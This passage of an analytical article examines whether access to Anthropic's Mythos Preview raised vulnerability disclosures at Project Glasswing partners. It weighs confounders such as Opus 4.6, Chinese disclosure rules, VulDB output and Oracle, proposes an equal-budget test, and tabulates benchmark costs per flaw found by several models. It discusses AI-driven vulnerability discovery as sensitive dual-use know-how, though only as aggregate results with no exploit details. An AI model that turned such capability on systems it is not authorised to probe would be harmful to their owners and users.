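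Anthropic didn't choose its partners at random either. All 13 are American, and most make operating systems, browsers, network equipment or other software that many companies depend on. These firms may have been about to search their code more thoroughly anyway. Google and Microsoft had their own AI systems for this. By contrast, two thirds of the Chinese group's vulnerabilities came from five companies, led by the router makers Tenda and TOTOLINK.

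### March, China's rules and Oracle

Disclosures by Glasswing firms nearly doubled in March, before the launch. Mosk attributes this to early use, because Anthropic said that many partners had already had the model for several weeks. Disclosure would have had to be fast for this to explain the rise. Before the firms had access, half of their vulnerabilities were published more than 75 days after an identifier was reserved, so many flaws found in March should have been published in May or June.

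Opus 4.6 is another possible cause of the early rise, since Anthropic released it in February. When Mosk allows for a separate change from February onwards, the estimated effect of Mythos Preview falls from 120% to 63%, and the earlier change accounts for a 57% rise. Some of that 57% may be due to Mythos Preview, because March falls in the earlier period. In the version that gives more weight to firms with many vulnerabilities, the earlier change is only 20% and not statistically significant. Disclosures in that version nearly triple after the launch, so most of the rise at the largest vendors came after they gained access.

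If China's disclosure rules had become stricter in 2026, they would have lowered the Chinese count and made the Glasswing effect look larger. Since 2021, Chinese vendors have had to report flaws in their products to a ministry within two days, and researchers may not publish details before a fix exists. Mosk found no sign that the rules had tightened. After the launch, Chinese vendors themselves published 62 vulnerabilities a month, up from 46, and independent issuers published 123, up from 99. Public data cannot show whether the authorities kept other flaws out of the databases.

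VulDB, an independent issuer, published 44% of the Chinese firms' CVE records. It issued 172 for them in April but only 85, 34 and 18 in May, June and July. This ordinary distortion made the Chinese group's counts look unusually low in early summer, just as the Glasswing firms pulled ahead. The main estimate would probably be somewhat lower without this dip, though VulDB's output recovered in August.

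Disclosures also rose steeply over the summer at firms outside the original programme. Oracle published about 28 vulnerabilities a month before the launch, 67 a month in April and May, and 719 a month from June to September, more than Google or Microsoft. Oracle was not a launch partner, and Anthropic did not name the roughly 150 organisations that joined in June. If Oracle was among them, its rise supports the view that access to Mythos Preview matters. If it wasn't, a company could produce a surge as large as Google's without the model.

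Anthropic could reduce this uncertainty without a new experiment. It knows when each partner started using the model and how many credits that partner spent. If disclosures rose about equally at partners with high and low spending, spending would be a poor explanation for the rise.

### An experiment that would separate the causes

The cleanest test would give an old and a new model the same code and the same resources:

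1. Choose several programs in advance, including some heavily audited ones, and freeze one version of each.
2. Give both models the same tools and the same amount of money, for example $1,000, $10,000 and $100,000 per program, and repeat each search several times.
3. Remove the models' names from the reports, and let people who know the code decide which flaws are real. Count reports that a single fix would resolve as one flaw.
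4. Compare the confirmed flaws at each budget, and check which ones each model missed.

If the old model found as much for $100,000 as the new one did for $10,000, the new model would be worth a tenfold increase in budget. If the old model's results levelled off well below the new one's, more spending could not make it match the new model.

When researchers compare models on frozen code, the newer model's training data may describe flaws that were disclosed after the older model's training ended. Researchers can avoid this by using recent code whose flaws nobody has published, or by excluding flaws with a public fix. The comparison also depends on how they set the budget, because equal numbers of tokens (the units of text that models process) favour an expensive model, while equal spending favours a cheap one.

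Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in Firefox and Mythos Preview found 271, but these counts don't meet the conditions because the two searches differed in software, staff and budget. Anthropic's test on about a thousand open-source repositories comes closer, since it gave each model one run at each of roughly 7,000 entry points. Carlini and colleagues report that Opus 4.6 caused 150 to 175 crashes of the mildest kind and about 100 of the next kind, while Mythos Preview caused 595 across both kinds. Mythos Preview also took complete control of ten programs, which Opus 4.6 never did.

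Mythos Preview caused between 2.2 and 4 times as many crashes as Opus 4.6, depending on whether the first figure for Opus 4.6 already includes the second. This is the best public evidence of a gain in discovery at roughly equal effort, but a run can cost more with one model than with another, many crashes are not vulnerabilities, and Anthropic did the testing itself. The gain is also far smaller than the twelvefold difference in Firefox.

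### Equal budgets on the same code

By late 2026, outside researchers had run similar comparisons, though none included Mythos Preview. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models the same twelve components of a December 2025 version of Windows, without source code or hints. Each model could write up to three million tokens per component and had to prove every flaw by crashing the system. The researchers replayed each crash on fresh machines. One of the seven models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, then judged all the reports, including its own, and people corrected some of its decisions.

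GPT-6 Sol found 116 flaws, Claude Opus 5 found 56 and Grok 4.7 found 25. Sol and Grok each cost a little over $4,000, so Sol found 4.6 times as many flaws for almost the same money. Grok found 18 flaws with its first million tokens per component, 6 with the second and 1 with the third. Sol found 51 with its first million and another 43 with its third. Even with three million tokens per component, Grok found only about half as many flaws as Sol did with one million.

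In 77 of 110 finds of previously unknown flaws, another model had inspected the same function by the same point in its budget but never reported a flaw there. This is direct evidence that a bigger budget can't always replace a better model, and it weakens the idea that small models mainly need help deciding where to look. But tools mattered about as much as the model. Without the server that translates machine code into a more readable form, Sol found 23 flaws with two million tokens per component, about as many as Grok found with the server.

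*How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (Galea Curmi and Wilde, 2026) compared 24 combinations of model and software that searched for flaws in a program that passes requests to language models. Each combination searched the same version twice with the same scanning procedure, but they had no common budget. A review that included attempts to demonstrate the flaws confirmed the results. The table combines some of these results with those of Kim and colleagues. Neither cost figure includes the time people spent checking the reports.

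| Model | Windows kernel: flaws found | Cost per flaw | Request program: flaws per search | Cost per flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 116 | $37 | Not tested | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | 56 | $175 | 76.5 | $1.34 |
| Grok 4.7 | 25 | $165 | Not tested | – |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19 | $11 | Not tested | – |
| Kimi K3 | 15 | $165 | 83 | $1.09 |
| GLM 5.3 | 13 | $386 | 121 | $0.87 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Not tested | – | 49.5 | $1.17 |
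| Claude Opus 4.6 | Not tested | – | 65 | $1.01 |

Claude Opus 5 found only 18% more flaws than the older Opus 4.6 in the request program, and Opus 4.8 found fewer than either. The cost per flaw rose slightly. Part of the difference may be chance, because two searches by the same model can overlap by as little as a third. No model found more than about 60% of the 265 flaws the models found in total, so somebody with more money could find many more by running several models.

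Instructions mattered more than the version of Claude, at least for weaker models. Galea Curmi and Wilde found that detailed instructions raised the count for GLM 5.1, an earlier open-weight model, from 30.5 to 71.5, but raised GPT-5.5's only from 80 to 86.5. A team's finds can therefore increase suddenly when it improves its search software, even if it keeps the same model.

Tests on known flaws in Java programs show a similar pattern in costs. In *Contextualizing Sink Knowledge for Java Vulnerability Discovery* (2026), expensive models exploited 37 to 41 of 54 flaws at $66 to $74 each. The open-weight GLM-5 exploited 35 at about $11 each. The expensive models therefore cost roughly six times as much per flaw but exploited only slightly more flaws.

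The ranking of models can reverse from one kind of code to another. GLM 5.3 found 1.6 times as many flaws as Opus 5 in the request program, but Opus 5 found more than four times as many in the Windows kernel. The tests also used different tools and budgets, but the costs suggest that the kernel flaws were far harder to find. When a flaw costs about a dollar to find, many models can find it, so the number found depends mostly on how many searches are run. A rise in disclosures for such software is therefore weak evidence of a better model, while the same rise in a well-searched kernel is stronger evidence.
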